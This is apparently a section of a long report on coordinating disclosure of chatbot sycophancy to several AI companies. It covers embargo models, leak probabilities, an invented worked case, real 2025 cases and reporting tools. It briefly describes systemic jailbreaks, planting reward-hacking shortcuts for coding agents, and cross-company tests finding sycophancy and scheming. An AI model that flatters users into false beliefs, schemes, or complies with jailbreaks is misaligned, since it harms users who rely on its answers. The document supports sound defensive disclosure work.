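In Householder and Spring's model, "fix ready" is a yes-or-no event, but a repair for sycophancy is a matter of degree and counts as a fix only if it brings the rate of sycophancy below an agreed limit. Every event in the model is also irreversible, whereas a company's next release could bring back the old rate.

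Public awareness is also unclear. Many people already know that chatbots flatter their users, so only the eight companies' rates are new. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (2025) separates disclosure of an unknown flaw from notification about a known one, and reporting the sycophancy finding looks more like notification. Under Vultron, a participant could reasonably argue that no embargo is possible because the public already knows about the flaw.

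### When harm comes first and nobody publishes an exploit

The model has no event for harm without an attacker. The nearest equivalent is the last row of the table, and in the example of the eight chatbots, the harm began before anyone ran a test. CERT/CC considers the process a complete failure if attacks occur before the vendor knows about the flaw. Only 13 of the 70 possible orders start with attacks, and the best of those satisfies seven of the twelve preferences. A sycophancy report would therefore look like a badly handled security case, even if everyone handled it perfectly.

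If the researcher instead leaves out attacks and exploits because neither occurs, nine of the twelve preferences no longer apply, since they all involve an attack or an exploit. The remaining three are that the vendor should know about the flaw, have a fix ready and see it deployed before the public learns of the flaw. Following them literally would mean telling users nothing about the flaw until every company has repaired its chatbot.

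CERT/CC's reasons for these three preferences mostly don't apply here. It argues that the public can do nothing until a fix is ready, and that telling the public also tells attackers. But a user who hears about the sycophancy can ask a pharmacist about antibiotics the same day, and there are no attackers to tell. One reason still applies, which is that a vendor that learns of a flaw from the news has to answer worried customers while under pressure to produce a fix. That supports giving companies some notice, but they need much less time to prepare for questions than to retrain a model.

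Hosted chatbots also make it easy to achieve the most impressive ordering, in which a fix reaches users before the public learns of the flaw. Vendors of ordinary software can rarely get a fix onto customers' machines that early, but a chatbot company could do it by switching to a new version without announcing the change. The company would earn the highest score for that ordering, even though people who had acted on the old version's advice would never learn that it was flawed.

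Vultron's ban on new embargoes after attacks leads to the opposite conclusion, at least if harm to users counts as an attack, because nobody could then start an embargo on the sycophancy finding. Counting such harm as an attack seems closer to the purpose of the ban, since secrecy can't prevent harm that has already started. But Householder and Spring never had to decide whether it counts, so their model can't be used to determine whether an embargo is justified.

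### How long a secret might last

Each additional company also makes an embargo harder to keep. If each party again has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking each month, the chance that none of n parties leaks in T months is 0.99 raised to the power nT.

| Parties | Months | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 79% |
| 40 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 3 | 30% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of parties multiplied by the number of months, so 40 parties for one month are as risky as eight parties for five. The leak rate of 1 percent per party per month is an assumption, and Manion's record of very few leaks suggests that it may be too high for ordinary cases. At 0.1 percent, 40 parties would have an 89 percent chance of keeping a secret for three months.

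The assumption that parties leak independently is also questionable. jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) describes vendors known for ignoring embargoes and publishing their fixes before others are ready. Other vendors release a fix quietly and assume the flaw is still secret, although researchers and attackers study patches to find out what changed. The risk is therefore concentrated in a few parties and probably rises as fixes near completion. If 39 parties never leaked and one had a 20 percent chance of leaking each month, the secret would have a 51 percent chance of lasting three months, and leaving out that one party would remove the risk. But if the only danger were a break-in to a shared mailing list, with a 1 percent chance each month, the secret would have a 97 percent chance of lasting three months however many parties were on the list.

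The formula also leaves out the chance that someone outside the embargo finds the flaw. Householder gives independent discovery as one of the main reasons embargoes end early, and anyone with access to a chatbot can measure its sycophancy. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance each month of publishing the same finding, the chance that an embargo among eight parties lasts three months would fall from 79 percent to 57 percent.

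A leak would do much less damage here than during Spectre's embargo. Users would learn early about rates the researcher was going to publish anyway. Some companies would have less time to prepare, and those that hadn't heard from the researcher might feel unfairly treated.

### The case for an embargo

Embargoes are usually meant to keep information from attackers, a reason that rarely applies to sycophancy. Reward hacking is a partial exception, since a saboteur could plant a tempting shortcut in files that a coding agent will read. A dishonest business might also want to know which incentives make a sales agent lie, although it could probably just tell the agent to lie. In such cases, the researcher can publish how often the flaw occurs and withhold the exact method, but this may not delay attackers for long. Open Source Security (2026) observes that language models now allow nearly anyone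 to find security vulnerabilities, and testing a chatbot's behavior takes less expertise.

Retraining can also take months, but a company can do it just as well after publication, so the need for repair time is a reason for patience and doesn't by itself require secrecy. A better argument for secrecy is that a company might respond to angry headlines with a hurried repair that creates new problems. That could happen, but a few months of silence is a large concession to make to avoid it, particularly when the companies haven't promised to use the time.

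The best reason for some delay is to avoid surprising the companies. The researcher may have tested an outdated version, scored neutral answers as agreement or used prompts that real users would never type. Companies can check the finding against their own records, and correcting an error before publication is better for everyone. Householder suggests a short embargo while a vendor checks whether a report is valid, with an extension if needed. For a sycophancy rate, two weeks would usually be enough to repeat the test and look for obvious mistakes, though a company that has to search private conversations might reasonably ask for longer.

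### The case for prompt publication

Users can protect themselves as soon as they know about the flaw. They can ask a question without revealing what they believe, check important answers elsewhere or switch to another chatbot. Businesses that build on the model can add an instruction to counter the flaw or warn their own customers.

A rough calculation shows how much a public warning might help. Suppose users bring 10,000 false health beliefs to one chatbot every day and it endorses 25 percent of them. It would then give 2,500 bad answers a day, or 225,000 during a 90-day embargo. If a warning led 2 percent of the users who received those answers to check them, it would protect 4,500 users.

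Now suppose publication also changes how quickly the company cuts the rate to 8 percent. Finishing a week sooner would spare users 11,900 bad answers, and finishing a week later would add the same number. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the effect on the speed of repair could easily matter more than the warning. For example, OpenAI quickly withdrew its GPT-4o update after it drew publicity, but OpenAI had an earlier version to restore.

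Publication also puts pressure on rivals. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering chatbot more and were more willing to return to it, so a company that is alone in fixing sycophancy might lose users to one that doesn't fix it. If the researcher publishes all eight rates together, customers and journalists can see which companies have the problem. Companies can play down the problem more easily when it is reported privately. Open Source Security describes how companies have tried, for financial reasons, to reclassify a reported vulnerability as an ordinary bug or lower its severity from critical to low.

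This pressure is only useful if the published rate measures what users experience. A company might lower its score and change little else.

### Publishing the finding but withholding some questions

Publishing the test questions makes developers more likely to train on them, because even companies that never received a report may accidentally collect the questions in a large set of web pages.

As with private reports, the remedy is to hold back part of the test. The researcher can write more questions than the study needs and divide them at random into two parts. The researcher then shares one part, along with the method, scoring rules and results, first with the companies and later with the public, and keeps the other part private. Because the split is random, a chatbot should show the flaw at about the same rate on both parts before any repair. If the rate later falls on the public questions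 but not on the private ones, the repair is probably too narrow.

Under this arrangement, users learn which chatbots have the flaw and how often it appears, and nothing they need is withheld. The arrangement therefore differs from an embargo, even though some material stays secret for longer.

Testing a repair with private questions has two practical difficulties. First, a company can record anything typed into its hosted chatbot, so the questions stop being private once the researcher uses them, and each retest needs a new batch. Second, companies can't check questions they haven't seen, so a careless or biased researcher could fail a good repair. A coordinator or another trusted third party could hold a copy of the private questions and confirm that they resemble the public ones.

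### An illustration, from discovery to publication

The following invented case again involves the eight hosted chatbots and the ninth organization, whose open-weight model family is the basis of two of the chatbots.

The researcher writes 2,000 questions that take a false belief for granted. She splits them at random, tests each chatbot on 1,000, and keeps the other 1,000 unused. All eight show the flaw at rates near 25 percent, with confidence intervals from about 22 to 28 percent. The ninth organization's own model has a rate of 24 percent, so the two derivatives probably inherited the flaw. She chooses 10 percent as the limit for calling the flaw fixed.

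On day 0, she writes to all nine organizations and to a coordinator, and proposes to publish on day 14. By default, a company that receives a report about an AI flaw doesn't pass it on, so she has to contact each organization herself or use a system such as FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several recipients. Each message gives the model version, the test dates, whether she used the website or a programming interface, the 1,000 test questions and that model's answers. If each of the ten recipients has a 1 percent chance of leaking the report in a month, the chance of no leak in two weeks is about 95 percent.

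She writes to each of the ten chatbot companies separately. Tyzenhaus (2018), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, warns that this doesn't scale when many vendors must act, and proposes a shared private space where vendors can talk directly. But the chatbot companies don't have to synchronize their fixes, so ten separate conversations are manageable.

The replies differ:

- **Day 3:** Company A asks for 90 days because retraining is slow. Under Vultron's rule, the 14 days stand and the longer period becomes a request for an extension. The researcher declines it, since Company A can continue retraining after publication.
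- **Day 5:** Company B shows that she tested a version it has since replaced. She tests the current version, gets 12 percent and corrects the report.
- **Day 6:** Company C doesn't wait for the others. It changes the standing instructions for its chatbot, and its rate falls to 15 percent.
- **Day 8:** The ninth organization confirms the finding and starts work on a new version. It alerts the two companies it knows about, but it can't reach everyone who has downloaded the model.
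- **Day 10:** Company D still hasn't answered. Vultron allows her to treat its silence as a refusal, so she sends a reminder and keeps to the date.

If another research group had published similar rates on day 9, she would have published immediately, because nothing would have been left to keep secret.

On day 14, she publishes the rate and confidence interval for each version. She also publishes the method and the 1,000 questions the companies have seen, so developers she missed can run the test themselves. She advises users to leave their own beliefs out of health questions and to check important answers with a professional. In the same notice, she names the affected open-weight versions and explains that other derivatives may have the same flaw.

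None of the chatbots has reached the 10 percent limit by then. CERT/CC considers a fix deployed before the public knows to be the best evidence of skill. On that ordering, the case scores −0.04, slightly worse than chance. It would have scored 1 if everyone had stayed silent for nine months, until the last company finished.

Three months after publication, she retests the chatbots on the public questions and on 500 of the private ones. Company A's rate is 6 percent on the public questions and 7 percent on the private ones. The upper end of the interval for the private questions is just under 10 percent, so Company A meets the limit. Company E's rate is 3 percent on the public questions and 19 percent on the private ones. That gap is much too large to be chance, so she reports that the company's repair doesn't extend beyond the published test. The ninth organization's new version also meets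 the limit. One of the two companies that build on its model has switched to the new version, while the other still offers the old one, which has a rate of 25 percent. She has 500 unused private questions for the next retest.

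## Records of AI findings sent to several companies at once

The researcher in the illustration kept a complete log of who replied, what they changed and whether the changes worked. Records of real cases are less complete. Three of the better-documented cases date from 2025: a jailbreak report that CERT/CC sent to seven companies, an exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a letter about sycophancy that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies. The jailbreak report doesn't concern a behavioral flaw, but its disclosure followed the usual security procedure more closely than the other two cases did.

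### Jailbreaks reported to rival companies

Researchers were already warning several developers at once in 2023. That July, Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also worked on competing companies' chatbots. They told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately before publishing. This gave the companies time to block the examples in the paper, but they had no general fix, so others could use the published method to make new ones.

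The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that two people reported. The first worked on eight companies' products and the second on seven of those eight. Because almost identical wording worked across the affected products, the center concluded that the weakness was systemic. It contacted the companies over about a month and published on April 25.

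| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

Five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's default 45 days, while X had about a third as long. CERT/CC gives no reason for the later dates. It lists X, the social network, as the vendor of Grok, which xAI developed. The two companies merged only in late March, so finding the right contact may have taken time. The difference is hard to justify on technical grounds, because each developer had to make its own fix, which under Manion's tiers would put them all in the first group to be notified.

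Microsoft's position is even less clear. CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot assistant as affected by both jailbreaks but doesn't list Microsoft as a vendor. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected OpenAI to pass the report on, or it may have contacted Microsoft and left out the entry. A company that builds on someone else's model can easily be missed when a flaw is reported, as could the two companies with derivatives in the example of the eight chatbots.

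The note is also inconsistent about replies. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement and wrote that it had received none from the other six companies. Some companies may have replied informally, but a customer can't tell from the note which chatbots changed, or when. CERT/CC named products without giving model versions, so if a jailbreak worked again in May, the note's readers couldn't tell whether the repair had failed or a newer model had undone it.

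The note gives no sign that the report leaked, but this is weak evidence that embargoes among AI companies hold. The seven companies kept the secret for a combined 305 days, or about ten months. Even if each company had a 5 percent chance of leaking in any month, there would be a 59 percent chance of no leak over that time.

CERT/CC also had the usual reason for an embargo, since attackers can use a jailbreak. It rated both jailbreaks as low severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get instructions for making weapons or malicious software. Waiting 50 days to publish may have been sensible for these jailbreaks, but the same wait may not be sensible for sycophancy.

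### DeepSeek's objection

In its reply, DeepSeek accepted much of the report but rejected its premise. The example it received apparently contained text that looked like the chatbot's hidden instructions and internal settings. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made this text up, so no confidential information had leaked. It classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

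The note gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the vendors whose products the jailbreak affects. DeepSeek's status for the second jailbreak, and every other company's status for both, is "Unknown". DeepSeek objected to calling a jailbreak a vulnerability, but did not claim that the jailbreak failed on its chatbot. A customer who looked only at the status would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the chatbot had resisted the attack.

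DeepSeek's view of how to classify the two jailbreaks was reasonable. The CERT Coordination Center's machine-readable record lists no CVE numbers, so the jailbreaks went through a vulnerability coordinator without receiving an entry in the main public catalog. However, the makers of the affected chatbots presumably wanted to block the jailbreaks however they were classified, and DeepSeek promised improvements.

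One of the eight companies could reply to a sycophancy report in the same way. It might confirm that its chatbot endorses false beliefs in 25 percent of conversations but still describe itself as unaffected because no attacker is involved. The researcher could prevent some confusion by asking each company whether it measured a similar rate and, separately, whether it considers that rate a flaw. More testing can settle a disagreement about the rate, but someone else, such as the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, would need to judge whether it is a flaw.

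### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then used in ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings together on August 27.

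Anthropic tested for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. It reported that every model it studied, including its own, was sycophantic to some degree, except o3. This is the part of the exchange most like the example of the eight chatbots, except that the finder's own models also had the flaw. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

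OpenAI tested the Claude models for other problems. They were good at following a company's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming. Letting a model reason before it answered didn't always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

The results on hallucination, or making up facts, are harder to rank. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model might refuse 70 and get 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong. The second gives twice as many false answers but four times as many correct ones, 60 instead of 15. The two companies might therefore need to make opposite changes to deal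 with what looks like the same flaw. OpenAI's test also prevented the models from looking things up, so ordinary users might see fewer refusals and fewer false answers.

Even testing by a rival with a full-time safety team produced mistakes and unfair comparisons. OpenAI's automatic grader made errors in one jailbreak scenario, and once OpenAI corrected for them, the Claude models performed about as well as o3. In another test, OpenAI replayed to Claude prompts from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and said that Claude's good results were partly to be expected because of this. Claude may have other weaknesses that these prompts would not reveal. Both problems support giving a company some time to check a finding before publication, even when the finder is an expert.

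It isn't clear that the exchange led to any fixes. OpenAI wrote in its own report that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities and that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. But GPT-5 came out in early August, before the two reports, and OpenAI had been working on sycophancy at least since it withdrew the GPT-4o update that April. ChatGPT already had the newer model, so the findings came late for many people who had been using the older ones.

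The exchange also depended on the two companies' willingness to deal with each other. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August, accusing it of breaking the terms of service by having programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. The companies still published their reports, but a notification system that relies on rivals testing each other could stop working whenever they have a dispute.

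### The repeat that did not happen

Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped to test future models in the same way and to see other companies join in, according to Dataconomy. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second round that year. A summary of the report by the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier that year. Each company would have had programming access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

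OpenAI and Anthropic apparently dropped their plan to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's account that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". The account is third-hand and comes from a column about Microsoft's stock, so the details may be unreliable.

Ehsan suggests two reasons why such agreements are fragile. One is distillation, since a company that tests a rival's model could also train on its answers. That seems a weak reason in this case, because the proposed terms ruled out keeping data, and a rival's paying customers can collect answers anyway. The other is legal liability. A written warning would prove that a company knew of a danger, and Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said liability would be "enormous" if a company released a model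 after a rival had warned it.

If that worry is real, it also applies to reports from outside researchers. A company's lawyers might prefer not to receive a private report about sycophancy, or might advise against a frank reply. Publication weakens the incentive to avoid such reports, because a company can hardly claim ignorance of a flaw that newspapers have described. If a researcher gives companies two weeks' notice and then publishes, they gain little by avoiding the report.

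### A public letter about sycophancy

In the clearest case of many companies receiving notice of a behavioral flaw, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies on December 9, 2025, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their chatbots (Attorneys General, 2025). The signers represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California and Texas didn't sign, although 11 of the 13 addresses on the letter are in California. The letter became public the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, so there was effectively no embargo.

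The officials sent the letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Apple, Perplexity AI, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika. This list is broader than most researchers' lists because it includes makers of companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. The officials addressed the companies as distributors of chatbots, whether or not they had trained the model. Luka makes Replika, so the same business was addressed twice. The officials didn't write to DeepSeek, Mistral or Alibaba, although Cheng and colleagues had found sycophancy in models from all three.

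The officials cited press reports that linked chatbots to deaths, a murder-suicide and hospitalizations for psychosis, and said that many of their offices had received similar complaints. Unlike a researcher's evidence, theirs included no rates or model versions, so a company couldn't repeat a test or show that it had fixed the problem. They also defined "delusional output" loosely, as any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human. One of their sources is a medical case report of bromide poisoning influenced by AI use, which could have involved an ordinary factual error and no flattery.

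They were more specific about causes, citing Sharma and colleagues on raters' preference for agreeable answers and OpenAI's own account of how thumbs-up ratings had made GPT-4o more sycophantic. So their first request was that companies train the people who rate answers to recognize the problem.

The letter makes 16 requests in all. Several resemble the way companies handle security incidents, such as keeping a public log and setting deadlines for a response. However, the letter doesn't mention cybersecurity. The model it cites is product recall, with a reference to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's checklist for companies withdrawing dangerous goods. These are the requests that bear most directly on disclosure:

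| Request | How it would apply to a shared flaw |
|---|---|
| Recall a chatbot if its dangerous outputs can't be stopped | Possible for a hosted model, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight one |
| Publish response times, for example 24 hours for high-risk outputs | Long enough to change a chatbot's standing instructions, but not to retrain it |
| Publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and tests | Would let other developers try the same repair |
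| Tell users directly if they saw potentially harmful outputs | Would reach people who had already acted on bad advice |
| Let outsiders test models before release and publish without the company's approval | Would stop a company from using early access to block publication |

The request to tell users directly fills a gap in the security procedure. CERT/CC's model ends when a fix is deployed and the public knows about the flaw, but that doesn't help someone who took a chatbot's advice last month and never saw the news. A company that stores conversations could search them for likely cases and contact those users. It would have to decide how sure to be before contacting anyone, since a false alarm about someone's health or marriage could also do harm. Searching private conversations also raises a privacy problem, which the letter doesn't address.

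The officials asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, 38 days after the letter's date, but set no deadline for completing them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* adds that the companies were to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

There is little public evidence of how the companies replied. California Insider reported within days of the letter that OpenAI had told reporters its work was important and ongoing, and that Microsoft had declined to comment. Google and Character Technologies hadn't answered reporters by publication. The officials had asked for formal answers by email and hadn't promised to publish them, so the companies may have met the deadline without any public record of it.

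Attorneys general can apply pressure that a researcher can't. In their letter, they warned that failing to add safeguards might break state law, and some states later sued chatbot companies. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said in *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) that he expected his colleagues to stay active on the issue in the coming year. A company that would ignore a university's email might answer this letter, but its lawyers would probably write the reply and might admit less than an engineer would.

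Publishing the letter immediately had no obvious downside. It contained nothing that would help an attacker, and the harms it described had already occurred. Its main weakness was imprecision, which more secrecy wouldn't have fixed. A few weeks of private discussion might have produced better definitions and removed the duplicate recipient, but the officials could also have sought technical advice before writing the letter.

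### What a few uneven records can establish

The three cases from 2025 are easier to compare when the same facts stand side by side.

| | CERT/CC note | OpenAI and Anthropic | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Two individuals | The two developers | Public officials, using press reports, research and complaints |
| Recipients | Seven listed companies | Each other | 13 named companies |
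| Publication | 17 to 50 days after notice | Both reports on the same day | One day after the date of the letter |
| Public replies | One | OpenAI's comments in its own report | Brief comments to the press |
| Changes | Unnamed vendors changed their services | GPT-5, which was already on its way | None that anyone can clearly trace to the letter |

A coordinator contacted seven competing developers in about a month, including one in China, and got at least one substantive answer. Two rivals published unflattering results about each other on the same day. State officials told 13 companies about a behavioral flaw without an embargo, with no apparent harm from the lack of one. These cases are enough to show that competitors can cooperate and that a behavioral finding can be made public immediately.

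The cases are much less informative about how often such efforts succeed. An estimate of how often developers answer a coordinator, based on the one printed statement from seven companies, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 51 percent. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had sent statements, so the true number of companies that answered might be two or six.

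The records also don't show what notification changed. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models. If chatbots became less sycophantic after December 2025, the letter may have contributed, but so may lawsuits, bad publicity and better training methods. Comparing companies that received the letter with those that didn't wouldn't isolate its effect. Google received it, yet its Gemma models were far more sycophantic than its Gemini models in the 2026 test of 17 models, so something other than the letter must explain much of the variation.

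The public cases are probably unusual, too. If a researcher emails four companies, there may be no public record of it, whether they quietly fix the flaw or all ignore the email and the researcher gives up. A paper that reports how often a dozen models show a flaw may not mention whether anyone told the developers before publication. Cases become public mainly when a coordinator, a large company or a government publishes something, and companies have the most reason to answer those senders.

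Better records would take little extra work. CERT/CC already gives the date on which it notified each company, which shows that X had 17 days' notice and OpenAI had 50. For a behavioral flaw, the finder or coordinator could add the model version, the flaw's rate before notice, the company's own measurement, the date of any change and the rate on a later retest. If there is no company response to publish, the entry should record whether the company didn't reply or replied but didn't want its answer published. With a few dozen such entries, researchers could begin to check whether companies that get more notice produce better repairs.

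## Surveys of reporting channels and agreements between companies

The two people who found the 2025 jailbreaks could report them to CERT/CC, which then contacted the companies. A researcher with evidence of sycophancy has fewer places to send it. Most reporting systems are for attacks or for harm that has already happened, and the main agreement for sharing findings between AI companies has similar limits.

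### What existing reporting systems accept

*FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Anthropic and Google run one each, and OpenAI runs two. The other eight take reports about any company's AI. They are public databases and systems run by international organizations or by security bodies such as CERT/CC. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations, and nine offer a route to public disclosure.

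Few of these systems would clearly accept the sycophancy finding, because the researcher has measured a tendency and may not know of anyone it has harmed. The FLARE-AI team would call this a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Only five of the 12 systems they compared accept hazards, and none of the five belongs to a developer. Two of the five also coordinate with other organizations. One is a framework from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and was not yet open to public submissions. The other is Mozilla's 0DIN, a platform that pays people for finding weaknesses in AI.

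The security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the eight systems with a coordination process. But the FLARE-AI team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. Private sharing may be more common than this suggests, because it would be hard for outsiders to see.

The forms also leave out details that matter for behavioral flaws. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was. Most forms have only a field for the model's name, or a blank box for the rest. A missing detail, such as whether a memory feature was on, could explain why the company measures a different rate of sycophancy than the reporter did.

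The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none worked for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Some of the academics pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be severe across a society. The team therefore included two severity ratings in its form, one for individuals and one for society.

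A larger survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), gives a better idea of which companies would accept such a report. It examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide the underlying models, just 8 percent had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

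Among the policies that did mention AI, companies mostly accepted familiar security problems and disagreed about what a model says:

| Type of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Their results don't list sycophancy separately, but it is most similar to harmful output and hallucination. To explain why they excluded reports, eight companies said that certain problems had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that outsiders' results could not be reproduced reliably. A company could give all three reasons for excluding a report about a chatbot that agrees with a false belief in a quarter of conversations.

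Piao and colleagues found that some companies don't pay bounties for AI reports but accept them through a separate channel, and that Anthropic invites reports on any safety concern about its models. A researcher's best option at a large developer is therefore probably to write to the safety team, even if the security form is easier to find.

### How FLARE-AI would route a sycophancy report

The FLARE-AI team built a tool that lets a person fill in one form and send it to many organizations. In outline, it works like this:

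1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The other two answers determine whether the report describes an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.
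3. The reporter names the affected systems and can add contact details.
4. The tool asks only the questions that suit that type of report. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30.
5. The tool produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and it suggests recipients based on the systems named and the type of flaw.
6. The reporter changes the list if necessary, then sends the report or downloads it. The tool doesn't keep a copy by default.

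Suppose the researcher reports that chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek endorse false beliefs about health. She suspects that users have acted on the bad advice but has no documented case, and she sees no way an attacker could use the flaw. She answers no to all three questions, so the tool treats her finding as a hazard. Because she names the five models, the tool puts their developers on the suggested list. It can also direct a report to a particular team inside a company, such as the one responsible for safeguards or user support.

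It is less clear whether the report would go to CERT/CC. The tool's routing rules send security vulnerabilities there, which would exclude this report, but the team also writes that flaws affecting many systems trigger CERT/CC's process for cases with several vendors. If the researcher thought a dishonest seller could exploit the flaw, she would answer yes to the question about bad intent, and the report would count as a vulnerability. If she knew of a user who had been harmed, it would count as an incident, and the suggested list would include public incident databases. Two researchers with the same evidence could therefore send the report to different places.

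Most of this routing is still only planned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released the tool on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivers reports to a few organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, but Mistral and DeepSeek did not take part in the consultation. The researcher would probably have to download the file and email it to some of the five developers herself. The tool would still save her time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can otherwise take a day or more of form-filling.

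She would also have to decide whether to put all five results in one report. A joint report would show each developer its competitors' rates, which might embarrass some of them but would make the finding harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test. Five separate reports would keep the rates private until publication. The tool wouldn't find companies that had built on the five models, because the FLARE-AI team has deferred work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. In the example of the eight chatbots, the ninth organization would receive a report only if the researcher already knew about it.

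Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team watched security researchers report real flaws with early versions and fixed what confused them, but this testing shows only that people can complete the form. A proper test would compare flaws reported with the tool to flaws reported without it, measuring the share of affected developers that receive a report, reply and change something.

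### A center, a network or the reporter

Longpre and Appel proposed a more centralized arrangement in March 2025. Their AI Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to everyone involved in fixing the flaw, including developers, app makers, suppliers of training data, and websites that host open-weight models. For instance, if several companies had trained on the same dataset of users' votes, the center could alert whoever maintains it. A hosting site could put a warning on a model's page, where at least some of the people who build on the model would see it.

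The center would tell the public about flaws after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) compares the center to a public clearinghouse that records known flaws and what developers have done about them. In the same article, Longpre complained that reports now either disappear into a developer's inbox or become public shaming on social media. In April 2025 the group was discussing a pilot of the center with possible partners, but the tool it released in 2026 leaves reporters to route their own reports.

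A third possibility is a network of existing coordinators that pass reports to each other, which Manion preferred because he doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case. The three arrangements differ mainly in who makes the decisions:

| | One center | Network of coordinators | Routing by the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipients? | The center | Whichever coordinator takes the case, with help from others | The reporter, from a suggested list |
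| Who sets the date? | The center | A lead coordinator | The reporter |
| Main advantage | Can combine reports of the same flaw | Has contacts in several countries | No organization can hold up the report |
| Main risk | One backlog delays every case | Coordinators may disagree | Nobody looks for companies the reporter missed |

A center saves the most work when many people find the same flaws. Suppose 50 researchers each have a finding that concerns the same 20 developers. If they all write to every developer, the developers receive 1,000 reports in total. If they write to a center instead, it receives 50 reports, and if it recognizes that these describe only ten distinct flaws, it sends out 200. The center could also compare the researchers' rates and notice if one of them had used an unusual test.

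But a single center would have to refuse some cases, as CERT/CC does when a problem seems minor. If it refused 30 percent of valid reports about behavior, nobody would coordinate those cases. If there were three coordinators and each independently refused 30 percent, a researcher who tried all three would be refused by all of them only about 3 percent of the time. In practice they would probably have similar rules, so the advantage would be smaller.

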